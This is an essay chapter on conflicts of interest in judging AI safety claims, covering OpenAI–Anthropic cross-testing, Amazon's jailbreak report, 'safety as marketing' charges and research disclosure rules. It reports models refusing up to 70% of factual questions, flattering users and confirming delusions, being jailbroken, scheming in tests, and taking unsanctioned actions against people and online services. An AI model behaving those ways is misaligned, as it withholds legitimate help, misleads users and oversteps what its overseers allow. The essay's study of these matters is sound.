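A rival laboratory has much the same interest as a security vendor, since it gains when a competitor's model looks unsafe. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to make use of this rivalry by running their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. Both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

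Both companies published some results that favoured their competitor. The table draws on OpenAI's report and on Techzine's summary of both companies' tests, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

| Tester | Good for the competitor | Bad for the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them | Claude models were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini |
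| Anthropic | o3 held up well in difficult scenarios | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse |

Anthropic's tests also found faults in its own models, which regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. In OpenAI's tests for scheming, its own o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

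The companies had not agreed on common tests or scoring, and the scoring mattered. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. OpenAI acknowledged that the Claude models seemed aware of their uncertainty, but complained that so many refusals made them less useful.

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model gets 10 right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 70, while another gets 40 right, gets 50 wrong and refuses 10. The first model does better if the score counts wrong answers, and the second does better if it counts right ones. To compare them, a reader needs the number of right answers, wrong answers and refusals for each model.

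OpenAI disclosed one problem that made its competitor's Claude models look worse than they should have and another that made them look better. In one jailbreak test, the automated grader made mistakes, and after OpenAI accounted for them, the Claude models did about as well as o3. The test of conflicting instructions favored Claude because it reused prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, so the prompts did not target Claude's particular weaknesses. OpenAI warned readers against drawing "sweeping claims" from the comparison.

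OpenAI may have had little to lose by being candid in this case, because it was already replacing the models that Anthropic criticised. It had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, and it repeatedly mentioned in its report how much the new model had improved on them.

The two companies have not published a second joint exercise. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon after the first, in a dispute over terms of use that both companies said was unrelated to the tests. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to a deal on mutual testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a report that the deal had reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons.

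Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where a competitor's safeguards fail, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from the tester could also become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway and someone was harmed. These are plausible reasons for any company to hesitate, but nobody has confirmed that they ended this deal.

Anthropic has since run its own tests on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and published the results alongside those for its own models. Readers can compare the models, but only on scenarios that Anthropic chose. In 2025, readers could at least compare Anthropic's choice of scenarios with OpenAI's.

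### Amazon's private report on Anthropic

A safety critique from another company had much greater consequences in June 2026, although the public never got to examine it properly. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its own Nova models. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary that people could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models. Amazon also shared a report by its researchers. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos, and then placed them under export controls.

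Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was fairly simple, worked on other companies' models, and did not reveal a flaw in Fable's safety systems. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She said Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions that software defenders normally ask. More than 40 security specialists signed a letter urging the government to lift the restrictions. Two weeks after the ban began, the government told Anthropic it would relax the controls, according to Fortune (2026).

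Amazon's interests are little help in judging its report, because its investment gave it a reason to keep quiet and its competing models gave it a reason to speak up. It would help far more to know whether other models gave the same answers to the same questions, as Anthropic said they did. Llama's 96% provided that comparison in the Cisco test. Amazon declined to discuss the details, so outsiders had to rely on people to whom Anthropic had chosen to show the report.

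Anthropic and the White House then began working on common benchmarks for assessing future jailbreaks, according to a Politico report quoted in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* The benchmarks would cover how far an attacker got past the safeguards, which capabilities the attack exposed, and what harm could follow in practice. If officials had had such a standard earlier, they could have judged Amazon's findings without guessing at Amazon's motives.

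### The charge that safety warnings are marketing

Some competitors instead argue that AI companies exaggerate how dangerous their own models are. Sharka, the head of Domyn, told VandeHei that the systems are just "digital books" of data that do what people tell them to. He also thought the American companies wanted a delay so they could build AI that matched their hype.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, made a milder complaint on CNBC in July 2026. He said that the labs charged too much and had "irresponsibly" described their models as dangerous for everyone, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*. Karp did not accuse them of lying, and he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "historic figure." But Palantir competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which businesses and governments use AI, so it gains if their customers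 become dissatisfied.

The full argument that the warnings are marketing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies gain when people believe that their models are dangerous.
2. The companies issue warnings because of that gain.
3. The warnings are false or greatly exaggerated.
4. Customers and governments should therefore ignore them.

Some sources support the idea that fear is profitable. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning about extinction also advertises how powerful the technology is. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that such talk helps a few companies raise money by suggesting that only they can build AI safely. It also says the message is frightening for consumers, and cites a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively.

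A Fortune (2026) commentary compares AI companies with airlines, which learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising. Anthropic seems to have lost some business because of Amodei's warnings. One developer told Axios they were using its tools less, partly because of what he had said, and others blamed him for the government's restrictions. Warnings may therefore attract investors while driving away customers and prompting regulation, and nobody has shown that the companies benefit overall.

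The companies' motives for issuing the warnings are harder to establish. Alexander (2026) gives the strongest reply to the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which shows that in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest award for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger.

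This is good evidence that AI companies did not invent the fear to sell products. Serazio's milder point could still be right, because someone can sincerely believe a warning and still time or phrase it to suit a product launch. It also isn't evidence for any specific claim about a specific model, since a researcher who worried about superintelligence in 2013 could not have known what Mythos Preview would do in 2026.

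Sharka's case that the warnings are false is weak, judging by how the models behave. In August 2026 AISI, the British government institute, said it had documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes them as part of a series of cases in which models took unsanctioned action against people, organisations or online services during security tests. These actions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models only do what people tell them to. They are still far from evidence that AI could wipe out humanity, which would need a separate argument.

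Even if the companies had a strong motive to warn that their models are dangerous, that would not show the models are safe. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its model was dangerous, its warning is not evidence either way, and readers should rely on the other evidence.

The accusers also gain if people disbelieve the warnings. When Amodei spoke of an employment crisis just after unveiling Mythos Preview, his competitor Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing," according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Yet Altman and Karp had both issued bleak warnings about the disruption AI could cause. Digiday recalls that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fearmongering and of trying to monopolise AI. It reports that Nvidia then invested about $10 billion in Anthropic, and that Huang was soon praising Claude as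 "incredible."

The journalist Legum (2026), who does not sell a competing product, called Amodei's proposals for slowing down AI "relatively toothless" in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* and saw no real sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Legum's criticism is also easier to check than Sharka's, because it concerns what the company does rather than what its leaders secretly believe.

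### Warnings as a bid for favourable rules

Critics also accuse large AI companies of asking for regulation to keep out smaller competitors. US Vice President JD Vance hinted at this in Paris in February 2025. A year later, after seeing a new model, officials in the same administration were reconsidering their dismissal of AI safety, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

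People can test this charge against the laws that a company supports, and Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei says that when regulation was unpopular, Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI safety law, than the one the state passed. But the company also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, thought the draft would make it extremely difficult for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz (2026), who sets out both men's arguments in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than no law at all.

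Neither example fits the simplest version of the charge, in which a large company asks for heavy rules that only it can afford to follow. The draft bill looks more like an attempt to replace many state rules with lighter or more uniform federal ones. That would benefit Anthropic, but also most of its competitors.

### Costly and verifiable acts

People who believe a warning will often accept a loss because of it, and people who are only promoting a product usually won't. An act is useful evidence of sincerity if it would make little sense for someone who didn't believe the warning. Most of the examples from AI companies have another possible explanation:

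| Act | Cost | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn about AI, and gave up his shares | Probably millions of dollars | A wish for public attention |
| OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing safety | A delay in raising money | Finances or market conditions |
| Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release | Lost sales | Scarcity makes a product look more valuable |
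| Anthropic supported export controls | Lost sales abroad | The controls also hold back Chinese competitors |

Coxon's case is the clearest. A second Fortune (2026) commentary notes that giving up his shares protects him from the accusation that he stands to make millions. Two weeks before Sharka claimed that the companies were talking of doom to raise their share prices, *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had decided to delay its IPO. The delay weakens Sharka's argument about OpenAI, but not about Anthropic, which filed to sell shares in October.

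Calvin has listed actions by Anthropic that seem to conflict with its warnings, such as computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending to speed up AI research. He also noted that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied by listing actions that he says cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases the company had little choice for other reasons.

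The dropped promise counts for more than the computing deals, which Amodei calls ordinary business. Keeping the promise to stop would have been strong evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because stopping would have meant giving up a great deal in exactly the situation the company warns about. Amodei says the company needed more flexibility. That may be a sensible reason, but a company that did not take its own warnings seriously could give it too.

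Sacrifice shows only that people believe what they say, so Coxon could be sincere but mistaken. Outsiders need evidence they can check to find out whether a warning is true. A company could publish the tests behind its warning, or let outside evaluators report their findings without its approval. However, Stan describes how Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to control what such evaluators publish.

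A company could also make a forecast with a date. In September 2026, as Legum reports, Amodei warned that in six months to a year AI "could be capable of taking over the entire internet." The deadline makes this more useful than a general warning, but because he said "could," he could still claim to have been right if nothing happens. He could remove much of the doubt by naming a test he expects a model to pass by September 2027 and letting someone outside Anthropic run it.

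## What medicine, economics and AI require authors to disclose

Outsiders can seldom check what a company's leaders believe, but they can sometimes find out who paid for a study. Medical journals, economics journals and the largest AI conferences all require authors to disclose their interests. They differ on which interests count, how far back authors must look, and what happens to those who leave one out. These rules don't apply to posts on companies' own websites, where security firms published their tests of Anthropic's Mythos claims.

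### The rules compared

Many medical journals use the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). One journal, RMMJ, uses a version that requires authors to list all support for the work itself, however old, and other related interests from the past 36 months. "Related" is defined broadly, so an author who studies how common high blood pressure is should declare ties to every maker of blood-pressure drugs, even if the article never mentions their products. By the same logic, someone who tests one company's chatbot should declare money from any company that sells chatbots. EASE counts publication fees and help with writing as support, and an ICMJE draft of the form also covers non-financial relationships.

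The American Economic Association (2012) adopted its principles a little over three years after the 2008 financial crisis. It was responding to criticism that some economists were too close to businesses or the government, according to Inside Higher Ed. The association's *Disclosure Policy* requires authors to identify each interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in the past three years. An interested party is anyone with a financial, ideological or political stake related to the article. Access to data counts as support. Authors must also declare relevant board seats, even unpaid ones, and the interests of close relatives and partners.

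The American Economic Association's disclosure policy concerns possible financial or material gain. Under its *Disclosure Examples*, an author writing about family planning doesn't have to declare religious beliefs, but an author writing about tax rates must declare money from a pro-market foundation, even if the foundation did not pay for that paper.

The association also makes authors disclose whether anyone else had a right to review the paper before its release. Economists at central banks where managers review every research paper would therefore have to disclose that review. The same rule would be useful in AI for outside evaluators whose reports need a developer's approval.

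NeurIPS is a leading AI research conference. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors of accepted papers to list outside support from the 36 months before submission, including donated computing time. They must also list financial relationships of any size with organisations broadly relevant to the work, but not with an organisation already listed as their main affiliation. An AI company's employee who owns valuable shares in it can therefore name the company as their affiliation without disclosing the shares.

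ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to declare, at submission, any substantive conflict that others could reasonably think influenced the work. Its example is industry funding for research that evaluates or promotes the funder's own product. A critic with a commercial interest usually benefits from making someone else's product look bad. The general wording covers that interest too, but an author who reads only the example could miss this.

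| | Medicine (ICMJE form) | Economics (American Economic Association) | NeurIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Support for the work, and ties to anyone whose interests it may affect | Money, data or posts from parties with a stake in the article | Outside support, and financial ties to relevant organisations | Any substantive conflict that could seem to influence the work |
| Smallest amount | None set | $10,000 | None | None set |
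| Look-back period | Unlimited for the work itself, 36 months for the rest | Three years | 36 months | None set |
| Who declares | Every author | Every author, including for close relatives and partners | Authors of accepted papers | Authors of all submissions |
| Where readers find it | Usually in the article | With the published article | In the final paper | In the final paper, briefly |
| Who checks | Usually nobody, unless someone complains | Referees can read it, but there is no routine audit | The statement names nobody | Senior organisers read it and investigate suspected violations |
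| Penalty | Up to the journal, from a correction to retraction | Loss of acceptance, a public note, or action by the executive committee | None in the statement | Sanctions or rejection |

Whether an author must disclose a payment can depend on its size, its date and where the work is published. Suppose a professor publishes a test showing that a chatbot's safeguards are weak, two years after earning $8,000 for advising a company that sells filters for chatbots. She would have to declare the money in a medical journal or at NeurIPS, but not in an economics journal, where it falls below the threshold. At ICML, she would have to judge whether other people could reasonably think the money had influenced her. If she had done the advisory work four years before publishing the test, instead of two, only ICML's rule might still apply. None of these rules would apply if she published the test on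 the filter company's blog.

The rules also differ on who sees a disclosure during review. The American Economic Association lets its referees read the disclosure statements, so a referee who knows that a bank paid the author can look harder at the choice of baseline. ICML shows disclosures to its programme chairs and integrity chair but hides them from reviewers, who are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. The chairs may pass on limited details if they think a conflict matters. NeurIPS collects disclosures only after it has accepted a paper.

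Both conferences also ask authors and reviewers for their recent employers and collaborators, to help keep reviewing fair. NeurIPS (2026) uses three years of job history to avoid sending a paper to its authors' colleagues, and it may reject a paper without review if an author's profile is out of date. This information doesn't tell readers who paid for the research.

Almost all of these rules rely on authors to report their own interests, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that journals have few formal ways to check that a disclosure is accurate. American medicine has an unusual safeguard that AI research lacks. Drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments, so anyone can check whether a doctor who declares no interests has received any.

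The penalties can be serious if someone discovers an omission. The American Economic Association can withdraw its acceptance of a paper or post a notice that an author broke the policy. ICML keeps a list of people who have violated its ethics standards and may share it with other conferences, journals or organisations that ask.

### Blogs, system cards and preprints

A conference's rules apply only to people who submit papers to it. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, AISLE's reply, and Cisco's announcement about DeepSeek all appeared outside conferences and journals. System cards, the reports that AI developers publish with new models to describe their abilities and risks, also appear outside them. The companies could choose what to disclose about free credits, early access or the shares their authors held.

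Research papers can also fall outside the disclosure rules. Authors often post a paper online as a preprint before submitting it anywhere, and some never submit it. NeurIPS asks for a disclosure statement only in the final version, so a preprint can circulate for months without one, and a rejected paper may never need one.

The American Economic Association comes closest to covering this kind of publication. It urges economists to follow its disclosure principles in newspaper columns, radio and television commentary, and testimony to legislators. It cannot require this, since it does not control what newspapers print. An AI conference could likewise ask its members to disclose their interests in blog posts about competitors' models. In a post on a company's own site, the disclosure would usually be a sentence explaining what the company sells and how it would gain if readers agreed.

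### Ghostwriting and the glyphosate review

A disclosure form is of little use if the people who sign a paper didn't write it. Ghostwriting is writing all or part of a paper without being named as an author. If the ghostwriter works for a company, readers may mistake the company's judgement of its own product for an independent one.

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the safety of the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The named authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto, the company that developed Roundup. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so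 to speak." The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way.

The review nevertheless stood for another eight years. Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes found that it was among the 0.1% most cited articles on glyphosate and that researchers and policymakers were still citing it without criticism, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). They wrote to the journal in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of its chief editors, said theirs was the first complaint to reach him directly. He investigated for about a month, and the journal retracted the review in November.

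Van den Berg gave several reasons. Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the review, and nobody could tell which parts. The authors had relied on unpublished Monsanto studies to conclude that glyphosate did not cause cancer, although other studies existed. Nestle (2026), quoting the retraction notice, adds that Monsanto may have made undisclosed payments to the authors for the work. The US Environmental Protection Agency said its new assessment of glyphosate would not rely on the review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

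Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the review had acknowledged the company's help. In the acknowledgments, the authors thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and for many discussions. Readers in 2000 could therefore see that Monsanto was involved, but they could not tell from this whether its employees had written any of the text. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, looked into the charge in 2017 and found no evidence that he broke its rule against ghostwriting.

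In July 2026, 66 scientists called on the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026) that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, the review disclosed the omission, and later reviewers who saw those studies reached similar conclusions. They also object that van den Berg apparently never contacted the Monsanto scientists the review thanked by name.

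Those objections are reasonable if the question is whether glyphosate is safe. Van den Berg took no position on that, and the retraction is not evidence that the review's conclusion was false. But the named authors had vouched for the review as their own judgement, and the email is good evidence that at least part of it was Monsanto's. A reader can believe the conclusion and still think the journal should not present the review as independent.

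Both sides in the argument over the retraction have interests. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research, and Borgert and colleagues link the fund to lawsuits against industry. Kaurov and Oreskes apparently disclosed the funding, since Borgert and colleagues cite their paper as the source for it. Of the 66 signatories, 56 declared nothing. The other ten reported jobs, consulting or legal and regulatory work connected with glyphosate over the past five years, but they named no companies in their statement. Christopher Borgert, the corresponding author, disclosed that he had taken part in regulatory or legal proceedings, but not on whose behalf.

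Some of the signatories were also defending their own work. Helmut Greim led a 2015 review that the editorial cites in support of the retracted one. Williams was the first author of a 2016 paper that the editorial also relies on and attributes to "four independent expert panels." The reference list shows that a journal corrected that paper in 2018. That year, three of Williams's papers on glyphosate received long corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or the company's part in the work.

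The Monsanto emails came out only because of a lawsuit, and most companies never have to publish theirs. In the AlphaChip dispute, Google's researchers similarly accused Markov of citing a study without telling readers that he had helped write it. ICML tells authors to include everyone who contributed significantly, and under EASE's list they would have to disclose help with writing. But a conference has no routine way to find out that a company wrote a paper if everyone involved keeps quiet.

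### How common interests are, and how often authors omit them

Several researchers have tried to count interests in AI and related fields. Their figures vary widely, partly because they counted different things.

| Study | What counted | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* | An author who gives a company as an affiliation | 58,687 papers on language AI | 28% of all papers, and more than a third in 2024 |
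| *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* | Recent funding from, work for or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft | 295 papers in leading journals | 49% had a tie, but only 20% showed one |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Funding from Meta | Meta's list of recipients and a database of papers | Over 1,000 recipients, but 472 papers acknowledging the company |
| Casper and colleagues | A post at a for-profit company that the article did not list | One article on AI policy | 5 of 17 authors |

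In the language-AI study, a computer program sorted the affiliations printed on each paper into companies and other organisations. A paper by Google engineers therefore counts as having a conflict of interest, even though the paper discloses their employer. The study doesn't count a professor's undeclared grant from Google, because the professor's printed affiliation is a university. Its results show how closely companies and universities work together rather than how much authors hide. About nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an author from outside industry.

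The share of papers with a company author was below 25% from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. It was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, compared with 18% at workshops. Companies may produce more of the work that top conferences want, or the conferences may prefer papers from well-known companies. The study could not separate these explanations. It recommends that authors tick a box at submission and describe any conflict, which would at least reveal grants and consulting.

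Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for funding that authors had not disclosed. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its open grants or fellowships, yet the researchers found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. This comparison is only suggestive, because some recipients may have published nothing relevant and others may have published several papers.

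Individual articles provided better evidence. In several, the authors thanked a company for funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. Authors trying to hide the money would be unlikely to thank the company for it, which suggests they were more likely confused about what counts as a competing interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues agree, and suspect that researchers often regard their ties to industry as irrelevant to their choices. They recommend that journals ask authors more than once and share a database of declared interests. They would also let journals retract papers whose authors failed to declare a conflict.

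Bak-Coleman and three co-authors then counted industry ties more systematically in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They searched public records for each author's ties to the four companies and checked every funding and employment tie by hand. A tie counted if it fell within the period the journal requires authors to disclose, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

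About three in five of the papers with a tie did not disclose it anywhere, even in the affiliations or acknowledgments. The study found no clear evidence that authors disclosed long relationships more often than short ones. The disclosure rate was about 58% for ten years of funding or collaboration and about 52% for a single year, a difference that could be due to chance.

But the definition is broad. The most common kind of tie was collaboration, and an author who had recently written a paper with a Google employee would count even without receiving any money. A tie to one company also counted when the paper was about another. The researchers deliberately called these "disclosable ties" rather than conflicts of interest, and the result does not mean that half of the papers had authors on a company's payroll.

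On the other hand, the search missed many financial ties. The researchers checked public records against the CVs of some academics who had served as editors, and the records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. The search also missed most shareholdings, consulting work and unrestricted gifts. The true proportion of papers with ties is probably higher than 49%, though many of the missing payments may have gone to people the study had already counted.

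Editors and reviewers can also have interests, and readers almost never learn of them. Of the papers that an academic editor handled, 35% had an editor with a recent tie to one of the companies, and none of the published papers disclosed it. Among 82 reviewers who agreed to be named, about 30% had such ties. If anonymous reviewers had ties equally often, only about one paper in five had no author, editor or reviewer with industry ties. This estimate is rough because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't.

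The researchers did not release their data because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't check which ties they counted. They disclosed their own interests in detail. Two of them had given a paid talk at Amazon, and one had belonged to a team with a $50,000 Meta grant but received none of the money. Google and Meta had paid for accommodation at two conferences that some of them attended. They said they had not otherwise been funded by, collaborated with or worked for a company that runs a social media platform. They recommend this kind of wording over the usual "no competing interests," and it is more useful because a reader who finds an undisclosed grant or joint paper can show it is false.

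The five authors whose article Casper and colleagues criticised are the clearest case of omission. Both the American Economic Association's principles and NeurIPS's rule, which exempts only an author's main affiliation, would have required them to declare their company positions. But Casper and colleagues were criticising the article for its argument, so this case can't show how often other articles on AI policy omit the same information.

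### What one company disclosed

In September 2026, Stenstrom and colleagues at Iterate.ai published a test of eleven AI systems on office tasks such as reading spreadsheets and searching databases. They disclosed far more than their employer's name, the only detail about their jobs that NeurIPS would have required.

| What they disclosed | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
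|---|---|---|
| Iterate.ai sells AI systems to businesses, and some of the tested systems come from competitors | What each company sells | How far this influenced the choice of tasks |
| The test included no Iterate.ai product | The list of systems | How well the questions suit Iterate.ai's products |
| Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 for running the models | The published costs | That no other company gave credits or discounts |
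| They did not consult the vendors or offer them a reply | The vendors' own accounts | Whether better settings would have changed the scores |
| They never changed an answer or scoring rule after seeing a vendor's response | The published procedure | The answers themselves, which are secret |
| They withheld the name of one provider, whose terms forbid benchmarking | Other providers' public terms | The result from that provider |

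The second row matters because Iterate.ai first built the test to decide when its own products were ready for release. Leaving those products out of the ranking prevents the company from ranking itself first, but the questions may still favour systems that work like its own. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the conflict of interest "cannot be mitigated by design."

They also disclosed that they had used up the reserve questions they could have kept back to confirm the results later. An Iterate.ai employee controlled the decision to use them. Nobody can now retest the same systems on questions from this version that weren't used for the original scores.

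The authors did not consult the vendors, which is a real weakness because Iterate.ai could have asked each one to suggest settings. They disclosed this, so a vendor that disliked its score could fairly point to it. They also withheld one provider's name, which creates a different problem, much like the software licences in the AlphaChip dispute. By their own account, no outsider could repeat that provider's result, even in principle.

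Some of the most useful information appears outside the conflict-of-interest statement. The authors counted failed responses as wrong answers, then recalculated the scores without the failures, which moved GPT-5.6 Luna to the top of the ranking. Readers who disagree with the scoring rule can therefore see that it changes the result. The authors also found that four of the test's seven parts no longer separated the best systems, which makes the test less useful for ranking products.

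Because their questions are secret, Stenstrom and colleagues suggest applying their procedure to a public test written by someone else. Iterate.ai would then no longer choose the questions, and its competitors could run the same test.

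## What disclosure does to readers and to authors

Readers who learn that Iterate.ai sells AI systems still have to decide how much less to trust its scores. Researchers have studied such decisions in experiments with doctors, economists and students. Some people seem to distrust good studies too much, while others keep following a biased source almost as closely as before. Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it, sometimes for the worse.

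### Doctors reading about drug trials

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim, a physician and lawyer at Harvard, and eight colleagues published an experiment in the New England Journal of Medicine. They wrote 27 summaries of imaginary trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as blinding, sample size and length of follow-up. Each summary named the funder as a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health, or named no funder.

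Science-Based Medicine, which quotes the paper at length, explains that each doctor read three summaries, one for each drug. Together they covered every level of rigour and every funding statement. All the trials reported statistically significant benefits of similar size, so the doctors could not prefer a drug just because it had the best result.

The 269 doctors who took part were good at telling strong trials from weak ones. But they also gave lower ratings when a company had paid:

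| Doctors' judgement | Odds ratio, company funding against no stated funder | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The trial was highly rigorous | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.87 |
| Confidence in the results | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.98 |
| Willingness to prescribe the drug | 0.68 | 0.49 to 0.94 |

An odds ratio of 0.68 means that if half the doctors would have prescribed a drug when the summary named no funder, about 40% would have done so when it named a company. MDedge's *Just Say No to Industry-Sponsored Studies?* overstates this drop as "32% less likely" because it treats odds as probabilities. The gap between company and NIH funding was wider. Hostility to drug companies is an unlikely explanation, because 76% of the doctors had received industry support.

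Kesselheim was most concerned that doctors marked down company trials "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies" (Medical Xpress, *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?*, 2012). He thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder, and that doctors who distrusted all company research might deny patients good treatments. "Believe the data," an editorial in the same issue, also regretted the doctors' reaction, according to a summary from NEJM Journal Watch. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's blog, defended the doctors.

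The doctors had a reasonable defence. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a summary can't reveal withheld data, unpublished trials or a ghostwriter. If these problems are more common in company research, it makes sense to trust even a rigorous company trial somewhat less, though nobody knows exactly how much less. Oostrom's finding on selective publication supports this. So although the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment applied a similar discount to strong and weak trials, the experiment can't show that the discount was too large.

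The study also can't show how much of the doctors' distrust came from the trial's funding and how much came from the lead author's financial tie to the company, because the summaries that named a company disclosed both.

Two other experiments found less evidence that disclosure affects doctors' judgement. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing company funding made no detectable difference to how credible they considered a fictitious drug trial. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive result. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a French experiment, gave general practitioners summaries of real company-funded trials and found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. The experiment was designed to detect only a large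 difference, so it could have missed a modest effect like the one Kesselheim found.

Even people whose job is to judge research may not know what to do with a disclosure. Leslie John of Harvard and colleagues randomly varied whether a medical journal's peer reviewers saw authors' conflicts of interest while assessing real papers. Most reviewers had said they could correct for bias if they knew about a conflict, but most did not change their assessments. The journal's editor-in-chief, Michael Callaham, told Carnegie Mellon University that even experienced reviewers usually cannot describe a specific way to do this correction.

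### How much trust economists take away

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, tested a wider range of interests. They surveyed members of leading economics research networks, a larger group of ordinary academic economists, and 1,500 people who matched the US population. The response rate was about 18% among the leading economists and 8% among the ordinary ones.

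Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings, seven of them in economics, and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned about a possible conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust. The researchers had told them that all the papers came from reputable peer-reviewed journals. They also randomly varied details such as the size of a payment.

Trust in the economics papers fell by about 30% on average. It fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among the leading ones. The kind of conflict mattered a great deal:

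| What the reader learned | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
| The author had received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| The author of a paper finding chief executives underpaid wanted a seat on a company board | −42% |
| The author had received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The data were private, and the result favoured the industry | −27% |
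| The data were private, and the result went against the industry | −13% |
| The author had already written a book defending the same conclusion | −12% |
| The company that supplied the data had given up its right to review the paper | +12% |

When the author's fee was a hundred times larger, readers' trust fell by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues think this fits the idea that bias comes from motivated reasoning (believing what it suits you to believe) rather than from researchers selling their conclusions. But the survey measured what readers believe about bias, which is weak evidence of how bias arises.

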